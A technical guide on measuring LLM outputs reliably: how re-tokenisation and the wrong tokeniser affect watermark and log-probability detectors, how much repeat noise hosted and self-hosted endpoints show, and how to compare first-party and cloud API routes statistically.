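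The watermark did not influence the new tokens, so each is green only by chance, and two out of eight is the expected number. The original six were a little unusual, since at the text's overall green rate of 37.5% they would contain 2.25 green tokens on average. If they had contained 2.25, the re-encoded score would be about 3.94.

A detector would still easily find a strong watermark after the same changes. If 100 of the 200 original tokens were green, *z* would be 8.16. Even if all six affected tokens were green and none of their eight replacements were, *z* would fall only to 7.07. Re-tokenisation therefore matters most for texts with weak signals, including short ones. A text in which 37.5% of tokens are green needs 192 tokens to reach a *z* of 4.

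Yan and Murawaki measured how much detection improves when a model avoids tokens that change when its output is re-tokenised. Their software checked for mismatches during generation. If one persisted for two more tokens, it went back and drew a different token. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, with 500 texts of 200 tokens for each version of each watermark. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

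| Watermark | Earlier tokens used | Mean strength, ordinary | Mean strength, mismatches avoided | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, mismatches avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0 | 7.76 | 7.77 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| LeftHash | 1 | 7.58 | 7.73 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| SelfHash | 4 | 7.33 | 7.44 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Gumbel | 5 | 21.43 | 23.60 | 0.952 | 0.956 |

The strength scales differ between watermarks, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Within each row, avoiding mismatches made little difference to the AUROC. Mean strength hardly changed for Unigram, which uses one green list for the whole text, so a changed token can't affect its neighbour.

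Individual texts can change by more than these averages. In the earlier measurements, about a third of Llama 2's 200-token texts contained a mismatch. If the same was true here, LeftHash's average gain of 0.15 would correspond to about 0.45 per affected text, close to the drop in the constructed case. This estimate is rough because going back to draw another token also changed the texts themselves.

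### Watermarks that carry an identifier

Some watermarks contain a message, such as a number that identifies the user. The watermark from Janas and colleagues turns a 24-bit identifier into a 127-bit codeword and stores one bit in each token. The previous token and the key divide the vocabulary into halves, one for 0 and one for 1. To recover the identifier, the detector reads one bit per token and looks for the closest of about 16.8 million codewords.

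A single extra token shifts every later bit by one position. Here is a shortened example with eight bits:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Codeword | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Detected bits, with an extra 0 after the third | 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 |

The Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences differ, is 4. The Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. It is only 2 here, because the detector can delete the extra 0 and add the missing 0 at the end.

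The gap is much larger for the full codeword. With the Hamming distance, the detector is guaranteed to find the right codeword if at most 17 of the 127 bits are wrong. If an extra token appears after the 20th bit, the other 107 positions contain shifted bits, and about 53 of them will be wrong by chance.

Janas and colleagues explain that recovery typically fails after such a shift if the detector uses the Hamming distance or the standard error-correcting code BCH, while the Levenshtein version is only marginally affected. Their software checks the number of tokens during generation to avoid these failures. Mismatches that the check misses affect only a few bits, which the codeword can usually correct.

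### Using the wrong tokeniser

A round-trip error changes a few tokens, but a detector with the wrong tokeniser gets nearly all of them wrong. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) compares how six tokenisers encode the same words. All six encode "model", with a leading space, as one token, but its ID is 1566 for Pythia, 1614 for Qwen2.5 and different again for each of the other four. The word "watermark", also with a leading space, is one token for Qwen2.5, two for Pythia and three for TinyLlama. A green list built from one model's IDs is therefore almost useless for detecting a watermark in another model's text.

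Wang and Li generated watermarked texts with three small open-weight models, then tested the same texts with different detector tokenisers. They set each threshold so that 1% of human-written texts exceeded it. The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts that each detector found. KGW is the green-list method described above, and SynthID comes from Google DeepMind.

| Detector | Correct tokeniser | Wrong tokeniser, web text | Wrong tokeniser, Wikipedia | Wrong tokeniser, long answers |
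|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| SynthID | 100.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| SIR | 96.5% | 1.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| EXP | 99.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| ITS | 98.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

A detector that flagged texts at random would find about 1%, so most of these results are near chance. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the AUROC was also mostly near 0.5, though it ranged from 0.26 to 0.81 across combinations of text and tokeniser. Some of this variation may come from the key, which can by chance put unusually many or few common words on the green list.

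The researchers replaced each tokeniser with one from a different model family. A tokeniser from another version of the same model might share most of its token IDs and interfere less with detection. But even two tokenisers for the same model name can give different IDs for every token, as in Google's Gemini example.

The size of the drop in the detector's score can help evaluators tell a wrong tokeniser from round-trip errors. If strongly watermarked texts score around 8 with the original IDs and around 0 after re-encoding, the detector probably has the wrong tokeniser. Round-trip errors are more likely to cause a drop of a few tenths in some texts and none in others.

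An evaluator who doesn't know the source of a text might try several tokenisers and flag the text if any of them gives a high score. This increases false positives. With six independent tests at a 1% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.85%. Wang and Li measured between 5.4% and 5.8%. Testing each tokeniser at a threshold of about 0.167% brings the overall false positive rate back to at most 1%, but a stricter threshold can miss more watermarks. The search also fails if the evaluator doesn't try the correct tokeniser.

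ByteMark avoids the problem by defining its watermark on the bytes of the text. The software gives each byte a secret score based on the key and the eight bytes before it, then favours tokens whose bytes have high average scores. The detector recalculates those scores from the text, so it doesn't need the model's token boundaries. It found 99.5% of watermarked texts on average. The method works only for models whose providers have adopted ByteMark, and doesn't help with text that already contains a token-based watermark.

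Evaluators may increasingly encounter these problems with commercial models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID in which a key and a few preceding words determine each word choice. The signal is weaker in short passages, factual text and code, where the model has fewer equally good options, so these texts are more likely to score near a detector's threshold.

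A missing watermark can also have causes unrelated to tokenisation. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, supported models watermark text on Anthropic's own services and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. But for some older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be unreliable at non-default temperature, top-p or top-k settings. An evaluator who ran Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 and found no watermark should consider the temperature setting first. Anthropic currently offers detection only to selected organisations.

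### Detectors that use log-probabilities

Other detectors test whether text is unusually predictable to a language model. They add up or average the tokens' log-probabilities and compare the result with a threshold. Different tokenisations of the same text can give different results.

The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that decode to it. Suppose a model about to write "boxes" gives `box` + `es` a probability of 0.0900, `box` + `e` + `s` a probability of 0.0006, and `bo` + `xes` a probability of 0.0004. If the remaining sequences have negligible probabilities, the text "boxes" has a probability of 0.0910.

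| What the evaluator scores | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens the model happened to produce, bo, xes | 0.0004 | −7.82 |
| The canonical tokens, box, es | 0.0900 | −2.41 |
| The text "boxes", however the model writes it | 0.0910 | −2.40 |

The log-probability of −7.82 is correct for the tokens the model produced, while −2.41 is a good approximation for the text. Calculating the exact value for a long text is impractical because too many token sequences can produce it. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob explain in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) that the canonical value is close to the exact one when a model puts nearly all of a text's probability on its canonical tokens, as trained models approximately do.

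Re-encoding can make text look less predictable. For LeftHash, Yan and Murawaki found that avoiding mismatches reduced average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, from 20.55 to 19.56. They suggest that the model may give very low probabilities to some tokens that re-encoding produces.

The number of tokens also matters if the detector averages log-probability over tokens. Suppose a text has a total log-probability of −300 and the detector flags averages above −1.49. At 200 tokens, the average is −1.500 and the detector doesn't flag the text. If re-tokenising produces 202 tokens with the same total, the average rises to −1.485 and the detector flags it. Dividing by the number of bytes instead removes this effect, because re-tokenising doesn't change the byte count, though it can still change the total.

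A different tokenisation also changes the context for later tokens. Wolf and colleagues tested this with the base model OLMo-2-1124-7B and twenty sentences they had constructed. They split one input token into two, left the text unchanged, and measured the negative log-likelihood of a fixed continuation, which is higher when the model assigns the continuation a lower probability. They repeated this for all 526 splits the vocabulary allowed.

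The median change in the continuation's negative log-probability was an increase of 0.11 nats (natural-log units), which made the continuation about 10% less probable. The largest increase, 4.02 nats, made it about 56 times less probable. In 39.2% of cases, the split made the continuation more probable. Among the splits that made it less probable, the tenth with the largest increases accounted for a third of the total increase.

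They then split more tokens in 16 of the sentences, up to 20 per sentence. On average, the continuation became less likely as the number of splits grew, but the rate varied widely between sentences. Differences between sentences explained 43% of the variation, while the trend common to all of them explained 36%. An evaluator therefore can't correct for re-tokenisation by subtracting a fixed amount per changed token.

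The experiment tested every possible split, including many that a model might rarely produce itself, and measured only one base model. It shows how sensitive a log-probability can be to tokenisation, but doesn't give an error rate for a detector. Evaluators need to measure that rate on their own outputs.

Re-tokenising can also affect detectors that use a model's internal activations. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) found that different tokenisations of the same prompt gave different activations in OLMo-2 7B. During training, the differences became much smaller in most layers but did not disappear, and the average difference grew in the final layer. Tokenisation can also change whether a model refuses a request, so evaluators who measure refusals should save the prompt's token IDs.

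### Where a detected span starts and ends

A span detector marks part of a text, such as a person's name or a passage with a watermark. If it records that part as "tokens 57 to 60", the record depends on the original tokenisation. If re-tokenising adds one token near the start of the text, the same part becomes tokens 58 to 61.

The edge can also fall inside a token. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways this can happen when a model copies a passage from its input. The model may write "Hello" as two tokens, "Hel" and "lo", though it was one token in the input. In structured output, a single token may contain both an opening quotation mark and the first letters of the quoted word.

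Byte offsets avoid these problems because they refer to positions in the text. The example below uses the text "£6 boxes". In UTF-8, the pound sign takes two bytes and each of the other characters takes one. Counting starts at 0, and the end position is the first byte after the token.

| Token number | Original token | Bytes | Re-encoded token | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £ | 0–2 | £ | 0–2 |
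| 2 | 6 | 2–3 | 6 | 2–3 |
| 3 | space | 3–4 | space | 3–4 |
| 4 | bo | 4–6 | box | 4–7 |
| 5 | xes | 6–9 | es | 7–9 |

Suppose a detector flags the fifth original token, "xes". If the evaluator records only the token number, someone who re-encodes the text will find "es" instead. If the evaluator records bytes 6 to 9, anyone can find "xes". A detector that can flag only whole re-encoded tokens must choose between "es", which omits the "x", and "boxes", which adds "bo". The evaluator should record the rule for choosing between them.

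To calculate the offsets, the evaluator needs each token's length in bytes. Decoding each token separately can give the wrong length when a token contains only part of a character. Wang and Li instead used the tokeniser's vocabulary to build a table of the exact bytes for each token ID. They did this for 35 tokenisers and found that every ID had a defined entry. Special tokens that don't appear in the output have a length of zero.

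Each token's start position is then the total length of the tokens before it. The joined bytes should match the saved text exactly. If they don't, the decoder or evaluation script may have changed something, such as a space at the start.

Log-probabilities need an extra rule when a span covers only part of a token. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) splits the token's log-probability between spans in proportion to how many of its characters fall in each. If "box" has a log-probability of −0.90, the "x" gets a third of it, or −0.30. The total for the whole text stays the same, but the value for a short span is only approximate because the model never calculated a probability for that "x" alone.

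Byte offsets can't correct a detector's result if it used the wrong tokeniser to find the passage. Wang and Li had three models take turns writing parts of the same text, with the same watermarking method and key throughout. A KGW detector with one fixed tokeniser found the watermark only in the part written with that tokeniser, and its score stayed near zero elsewhere. An evaluator who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the watermark started or stopped where the model changed.

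### How to score and report saved outputs

When the original IDs are available, the evaluator can measure the effect of re-tokenisation directly:

1. Score the original token IDs with the tokeniser whose hash is in the log.
2. Convert the edges of every flagged span to byte offsets and check them against the saved text.
3. Decode and re-encode each output. Count how many outputs changed and how many tokens changed.
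4. Score the re-encoded tokens too, and report both scores for texts near the threshold.
5. If the detector will receive only text when it is in use, recalibrate it on re-encoded text.

Log-probability detectors are a partial exception to the first step. Human-written text has no original token IDs, so evaluators have to encode it from the text. If they score model outputs with the original IDs, part of the difference between human and model text may come from the tokenisation. They should compare the human text with re-encoded model outputs and report the scores from the original IDs separately.

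For the third step, Yan and Murawaki count a token as changed if no token in the other sequence covers exactly the same characters. In "£6 boxes", two tokens change in each version, or four out of ten in total. The evaluator should also compare the token IDs, because a count by position alone would have been zero in the Gemini example.

The evaluator can use the measured changes to decide which texts are near the threshold. If re-encoding never changed a score by more than 0.6 in a large sample, the results for texts scoring between 3.4 and 4.6 are the ones most likely to change. The evaluator should also report how many results changed in each direction. The following invented example covers 1,000 watermarked texts:

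| | Flagged after re-encoding | Not flagged after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with original IDs | 930 | 12 |
| Not flagged with original IDs | 5 | 53 |

The detection rate is 94.2% with the original token IDs and 93.5% after re-encoding. The difference is only 0.7 percentage points, but the result changed for 17 texts.

Recalibration means choosing the threshold again using text processed the same way as the text the detector will receive. Li recommends this because unwatermarked text may contain more or fewer green units than the formula predicts. The evaluator encodes a set of human-written texts, chooses a threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate, and checks that rate on different human texts. The evaluator must then measure the detection rate on re-encoded model outputs, because using the original IDs would make the detector look better than it will be in use.

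The number of human texts limits how strict a threshold the evaluator can check. With 1,000 texts and a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores. The same 1,000 texts are too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 32,000.

### When text-level graders make this irrelevant

Many evaluations grade only the text of the output. If a grader extracts "18" from the answer to Maya's question, it doesn't matter whether the model wrote the number as one token or two. The same is true for a program that runs generated code against tests or searches an answer for a particular word. A language model used as a grader encodes the text with its own tokeniser, so it also gets the same input whichever tokens the first model used.

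This holds only if the text is identical. If a decoder removes a space or an unfinished character, the grader's input changes, and in some programming languages a missing space can make working code fail. In evaluations with several turns, re-encoding an answer may also change what the model writes on the next turn, before grading starts.

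## Measuring how much one endpoint varies against itself

An endpoint may return different answers to identical requests, even at temperature 0. This variation is the endpoint's repeat noise. Suppose two routes give different answers to 20% of questions. That is no evidence of a difference between the routes if each also disagrees with its own earlier answers 20% of the time, but it is strong evidence if each repeats its own answers 99% of the time.

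In an experiment by Verma, Qwen3-8B answered 256 GSM8K questions with two attention backends, which are different programs for the same step in the model's calculations. The two backends produced different text on 55.1% of questions. In the baseline, repeated runs with one backend differed on only 0.86%, so the change of backend almost certainly caused most of the difference.

Hosted APIs are usually much noisier. In Zhu and Zhang's ranking test, median agreement between two same-day rounds was 87.9% for DeepSeek, 85.0% for OpenAI, 77.5% for Qwen and 74.0% for Mistral. If 15% of rankings differed between two routes to the OpenAI model, that would be no more than the difference between two rounds on the first route.

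Each route needs its own baseline. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that one Claude model repeated itself much more reliably on Bedrock than on Anthropic's API. If variation between repeated runs differs between two routes, the routes differ, even if their average scores are the same.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove the noise

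Small numerical differences can change an answer under greedy decoding when two tokens are nearly tied. These differences arise because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. The score for "18" is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04, and the score for "9" is 10.1.

| Order of addition | Calculation | Score for "18" | Token chosen |
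|---|---|---|---|
| Large number first | 10.0 + 0.04 rounds back to 10.0, four times | 10.0 | 9 |
| Small numbers first | The four contributions make 0.16, and 10.16 rounds to 10.2 | 10.2 | 18 |

Real systems add many more numbers and usually make much smaller errors, but a long answer gives these errors many chances to change a token.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on other customers' requests. The GPU splits a long sum into parts, adds them in parallel and combines the results. The fastest split depends on how many requests the server is processing together, so rounding for the same request may differ between busy and quiet times.

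Verma sent one prompt to Qwen3-8B alone and in batches. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the answer differed from the one produced alone starting at the 58th token, but in batches of 32 and 128 it matched. The difference did not appear in a later set of five repeats. More traffic therefore doesn't always mean more changes, and one prompt is too few to estimate how often they occur. Verma did not record how close the top two tokens were, so a near-tie is the likely but unconfirmed explanation.

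Prompt caching can also make identical requests return different outputs. When Suzuki sent identical requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash through the Gemini API on the same day, the outputs differed in 0.2% of pairs in which neither call used the cache and in 99.8% of pairs in which only one did. None of these differences changed the model's final decision. An evaluator who sends repeats in quick succession may therefore be measuring the difference between a first call and a cached one.

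### Replays within a day and across days

Zhu and Zhang originally wanted to use a Qwen model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They decided in advance that at least 99% of its rankings had to stay the same when they repeated the requests. They sent 100 requests, waited at least 24 hours and sent the same bytes again. Twenty-two of the 100 rankings changed, so they stopped the study.

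They first called this "overnight drift", but a follow-up experiment contradicted that explanation. They sent the same 100 requests in ten rounds, five on each of two days and at least two hours apart, then compared every pair of rounds.

| Rounds compared | Number of pairs | Median agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 20 | 80.5% |
| Different days | 25 | 80.0% |

The original 78% was within the 73% to 83% range for rounds on the same day. The endpoint varied about as much within a day as from one day to the next.

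The 45 comparisons came from only ten rounds, so they were not independent. To allow for this, the researchers resampled whole rounds and got a 95% interval of −3 to 4 percentage points for the difference between the two medians. They also tried all 252 ways of dividing the ten rounds into two groups of five, and 98% of these splits gave a difference at least as large as the observed one.

A second experiment over five days gave similar medians, 81.5% within a day and 81.0% across days. But the daily median ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%, so the amount of noise can change from day to day.

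Other endpoints may change more between days. Suzuki asked models whether medical device documents met particular requirements, sending each of 70 prompts five times a day on two days. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label, such as "Satisfied", in all five runs on a given day. But between the two days the label changed for one prompt through the Gemini API and for two through Google's cloud platform, which a one-day test would have missed.

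### Batch invariance on two servers

Batch-invariant software is meant to add numbers in the same order at any load. Two tests of this feature in vLLM gave different results.

| | Zhu and Zhang | Suzuki |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM version | 0.11.0 | 0.29.0 |
| GPU | RTX 4090 class | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Output compared | Ranking of ten solutions | Full text of a document assessment |
| One request at a time | 98.7% agreement | All outputs identical |
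| Under load, batch invariance on | 89.3% agreement | All 350 outputs identical |
| Under load, batch invariance off | Not reported | Text varied on 58 of 70 prompts |

Zhu and Zhang created the load with eight streams of background requests. Their agreement figures leave out malformed rankings. If these count as disagreements, agreement was 92.8% on the quiet server and 83.0% under load.

Suzuki sent the 70 prompts from eight senders at once, five times each, and changed only the batch invariance setting. Turning it on made the run take 18% longer. A second model, Qwen3-32B, gave a similar result. Its text varied on 50 of 57 prompts with batch invariance off and didn't vary at all with it on.

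Another of Suzuki's experiments suggests one reason the results differ. vLLM limits how many tokens it processes in one step, so it may split a long prompt across several steps. Suzuki lowered this limit from 16,600 tokens to 4,096 and repeated 776 assessments with batch invariance on. Every output stayed the same with one request at a time, but with eight at a time, 114 outputs changed in one run and 122 in another. How vLLM split each prompt depended on which other requests were waiting, and its batch-invariant mode did not correct for this.

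A low limit could therefore explain why agreement between Zhu and Zhang's repeated runs fell under load, but not why the runs still differed 1.3% of the time when the server was quiet. The older vLLM version, the GPU or the model may have contributed, but neither study tested these. Ranking ten similar solutions also creates many near-ties, which would make any remaining numerical differences easier to see.

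A self-hosted server is worth testing under the load it will have during the evaluation, even if batch invariance is on. Suzuki, who works for a company that sells the tested system, got the successful result on one GPU model, and nobody outside the company has reproduced it yet. Moving the system to an H100 GPU changed 34 of 776 labels, although a second H100 machine gave exactly the same results as the first. If a provider spreads requests across different GPU models, these fixed differences could look to its customers like noise between repeated runs.

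### What the 22.1% figure measures

*Same Prompt, Different Answer* (Rover, Siqueira and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between hosted and local models. Across 4,104 experiments, API models reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time on average, and local models 95.6%. In most of the experiments, models summarised scientific abstracts or extracted information from them.

| Model | Where it ran | Exact matches, extraction | Exact matches, summaries |
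|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Local | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Local | 98.7% | 94.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Local | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | API | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4 | API | 44.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | API | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar | API | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The 22.1% matches the average of the four figures for GPT-4 and Claude. Adding DeepSeek would raise the average to 40.7%. Perplexity is a special case because it searches the web before answering, so the text the model reads can change between requests.

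Rover and colleagues mostly did not use fixed seeds for the two models behind the 22.1%, although their abstract says they did. Their supplement lists only eight fixed-seed runs for GPT-4, whose main repeats used five different seeds, and Anthropic's API did not accept a seed. Seeds shouldn't matter under greedy decoding, but the GPT-4 requests were not identical.

The definition of an exact match is also unclear. The supplement defines the rate as the share of abstracts for which all five answers were identical. A single abstract could then score only 0 or 1, but the supplement gives two abstracts a score of 0.644. The researchers probably compared pairs of answers instead, which can give a much higher score. If four of the five answers are identical, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, for a score of 0.6, but the stated definition gives 0.

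The local models were also much smaller than most of the API models, so the two averages don't isolate the effect of hosting. A fairer comparison uses the same weights locally and through an API. In 2,900 experiments that Rover and colleagues added in May 2026, Llama 3 8B on Together AI's API repeated its code answers at least 92% of the time, as did the local models. The rate also depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o repeated 83.7% of its answers to programming problems but only 26.7% of those to GSM8K questions. An evaluator therefore can't use 22.1% as the expected rate for another endpoint.

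### How many repeats to run

Five identical answers are weak evidence that a prompt is stable. If an endpoint departs from its usual answer with probability *q*, the chance of *n* usual answers in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *q* that the evaluator can't yet rule out:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Identical answers in a row | Largest change probability not ruled out |
|---|---|
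| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Testing more prompts is usually a better way to learn about a whole benchmark than repeating a few many times. Suzuki calculates that if none of 70 prompts changes its label in five runs, probably fewer than 4.2% of such prompts would change. More repeats are worthwhile when a conclusion depends on one prompt.

A reasonable procedure for comparing two routes is:

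1. Choose about 100 prompts at random from the benchmark and save the exact requests.
2. Send the set twice to each route as a pilot, and check for failed calls and the rough amount of noise.
3. Choose the measure of agreement and any pass mark.
4. Run the set several times a day, at least two hours apart, on at least five days. Include busy and quiet hours.
5. In each round, send every request to both routes close together, and alternate which goes first. Otherwise, a difference between days could look like a difference between routes.
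6. Keep the number of simultaneous requests constant and record how many input tokens came from a cache.
7. Keep every answer, including those that disagree.

The pilot can save a lot of work. Zhu and Zhang made nearly 53,000 request attempts in their original study. They estimate that a pilot about 2% of that size would have shown that their pass marks could not be met.

### Separating prompts, draws and days

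Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, always gets 10 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 10. Its average score is 85%. Within one day, the score varies only because of the last 10 questions. The number of correct answers has a variance of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so its standard deviation is √2.5, or about 1.6 questions, which is 1.6 percentage points on a 100-question test.

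The usual formula for a percentage gives √(100 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 3.6 points, which is larger because it also includes variation between prompts. This figure is right for predicting the score on 100 new questions of the same kind, but too large for checking whether the same questions get the same score again.

To estimate the variation between days, the evaluator can compare daily averages. With five runs a day, random draws alone would give those averages a variance of 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. If their actual variance is 4.0, the remaining 3.5 is an estimate of the variance between days. For *D* days with *R* runs each, the variance of the overall average is:

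$$\frac{V_{\text{day}}}{D} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{D \times R}$$

The formula shows why it helps to spread the runs out:

| Schedule | Total runs | Variance of the average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 runs on one day | 25 | 3.5 + 0.1 = 3.6 | 1.9 points |
| 5 runs a day for 5 days | 25 | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 points |
| 2 runs a day for 10 days | 20 | 0.35 + 0.125 = 0.475 | 0.7 points |

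An evaluator who made all 25 runs on one day could not estimate the variation between days. They would see only the within-day variance of 0.1 and report a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about a sixth of the true value. Even five days give only a rough estimate, so the daily averages are worth publishing too. If the noise changes with the time of day, the evaluator can treat each round as a separate group in the same way.

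### Text, labels and scores can disagree

The same set of outputs can look unstable or almost perfectly stable, depending on what the evaluator compares.

| Experiment | Strict comparison | Looser comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Zhang, next-day replay | 78% of full rankings matched | 95% had the same top choice, and 98.6% of pairs of solutions kept their order |
| Suzuki, batch invariance off | 17% of prompts always gave the same text | 93% always gave the same label |
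| Verma, two attention backends | 44.9% of texts matched | Accuracy was 90.2% and 92.6% |

Exact text agreement fails if a single word changes, but a label changes only if the new wording leads to a different decision. The mean score can stay the same even when labels change, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out. In the example with 10 uncertain questions, two runs would disagree on about five questions on average, while their scores would typically differ by about two points.

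Measures of text similarity can also miss important changes. Rover and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge ten cases in which repeated runs differed on the health effects of air pollution. The model found contradictions in five of them, although a standard similarity measure scored the outputs above 0.97 out of 1.

The right measure depends on how people will use the result. Evaluators should choose it before seeing the data, because Zhu and Zhang could have used their replay to claim near-perfect stability by switching measures afterwards.

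If the result has to be a full ranking, the evaluator can average the ranks from several calls and treat the average as one measurement. In Zhu and Zhang's simulation, two single calls gave the same ranking about 80% of the time. Two averages of three calls agreed 94% of the time, and two averages of five agreed 98%. The evaluator has to fix the number of calls in advance and include all of them, since stopping when the answers agree would make the endpoint look more stable than it is.

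## Comparing decisions and scores across first-party and cloud routes

Once evaluators know how much each route varies on its own, they can test whether two routes give the same results by sending the same prompts to both and comparing the answers prompt by prompt. They need to make most decisions about the test before sending the first request.

### Setting up the comparison

An evaluator who wants to compare a developer's own API with a cloud platform can work in this order:

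1. **Choose the outcome and the equivalence margin.** The outcome might be the share of correct answers, the decision on each case, or how often repeated answers differ. The margin depends on how people will use the result, but Zhu and Zhang recommend measuring repeat noise in a pilot before fixing any threshold.
2. **Match the requests.** Both routes should get the same messages, tools, output schema and limits. If one route rejects a setting, the evaluator has to leave it out on both or record the mismatch. Suzuki used Python's standard HTTP client on every route, which avoids differences between the providers' own libraries.
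3. **Interleave the routes in time.** The script alternates between the two routes, as in the repeat-noise test. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) similarly compares providers only over shared time windows.
4. **Repeat each prompt equally often on both routes.** If a prompt counts as unstable when any run differs, extra runs can only raise the count. Ten runs on one route and five on the other would make the first look less stable.
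5. **Grade the answers without showing the route.** The script removes platform names and request IDs, then shuffles the answers. A language model grader also varies, so grading one route on Monday and the other on Tuesday could create a false difference. People who decide which failed calls to exclude shouldn't see the route either.
6. **Analyse by prompt.** Five answers to one prompt are not five independent pieces of evidence.

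The last step can change the conclusion completely. Suppose an evaluator sends 70 prompts to two routes five times each, and four prompts are right every time on one route and wrong every time on the other. A test that treats the runs as independent finds 20 differences in one direction and gives a p-value of about 0.000002. A test on the 70 prompts finds four differences and gives 0.125, which is weak evidence. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if the routes don't really differ.)

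Interleaving requests across routes protects the comparison against changes during the test. Suzuki had to drop a comparison of Gemini 3.5 Flash on two Google routes because one began serving Gemini 3.6 Flash under the old identifier while the other still served 3.5.

### Seven models through two routes each

Suzuki ran the medical device test five times a day on two days in October 2026. It covered seven commercial models, each accessed through both its developer's API and a cloud platform. Each of the 70 prompts contained public US Food and Drug Administration documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement, such as testing at least two meters. The model had to label the requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence.

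The label can vary widely between runs on a hard case. For one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave opposite labels in two of its five runs, citing a different study from the same document each time. In the other three runs, it answered "Cannot determine".

The table shows the number of prompts on which at least one of the five runs differed on the first day. The number for the developer's API comes first in each pair.

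| Model | Routes | Prompts | Label | Cited passages | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude API / Bedrock | 70 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude API / Bedrock | 70 | 12 / 10 | 29 / 28 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude API / Bedrock | 70 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI API / Azure | 20 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 20 / 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI API / Azure | 20 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 20 / 20 |
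| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini API / Google's Agent Platform | 70 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini API / Google's Agent Platform | 70 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more consistent through Bedrock than through the Claude API, although both routes used the same model version, a temperature of 0 and no reasoning. Results were similar on the second day. Over all ten runs, the model's label varied on 4 prompts through the Claude API and none through Bedrock. Its cited passages varied on 15 prompts through the Claude API and 1 through Bedrock, and its full output varied on 38 and 3, respectively.

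Suzuki detected no difference between routes for the other six models on the first day. Over both days, however, the two Gemini models' full outputs varied on more prompts through Google's Agent Platform than through the first-party route.

Bedrock's advantage for Haiku 4.5 in the main experiment is not a fixed property of the route and may not last. On 14 and 15 October, Suzuki sent the model 49 much shorter prompts, each with six passages from the documents. On the first day, 6.3% of pairs of outputs differed on the Claude API and none differed on Bedrock. On the second day, 3.1% differed on the Claude API and 24.3% on Bedrock.

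The test dates also limit some of the comparisons. Suzuki tested Haiku 4.5 on both routes on 4 and 5 October, starting at the same time each day. But the main runs for the two OpenAI models were on 4 and 5 October through OpenAI and on 7 and 8 October through Azure. Suzuki sent 20 of the shorter prompts to OpenAI again to compare the routes on the same days, so the same-day comparisons for these models use only 20 prompts. For Opus 5.5, Suzuki sent all 70 prompts through the Claude API again on 12 and 13 October, when the Bedrock runs took place.

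The counts measure consistency, not accuracy. A route that gave the same wrong label every time would have a count of zero. Two routes could both score zero even if one always answered "Satisfied" and the other always answered "Not satisfied". An evaluator could compare the decisions by taking the most common label for each prompt on each route and counting how often the two labels differ. They would also need the correct labels to compare accuracy.

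### The exact McNemar test

Suzuki used the exact McNemar test, which works for any yes-or-no result on matched prompts. Here the result is whether the label varied.

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Stable on Bedrock | Varied on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Stable on the Claude API | 66 | 0 |
| Varied on the Claude API | 4 | 0 |

The test excludes the 66 prompts on which the routes had the same result, leaving four discordant prompts. If neither route is more likely to vary, each discordant prompt is equally likely to favour either route. The probability that all four favour Bedrock is then (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625. All four favouring the other route would be equally unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.125.

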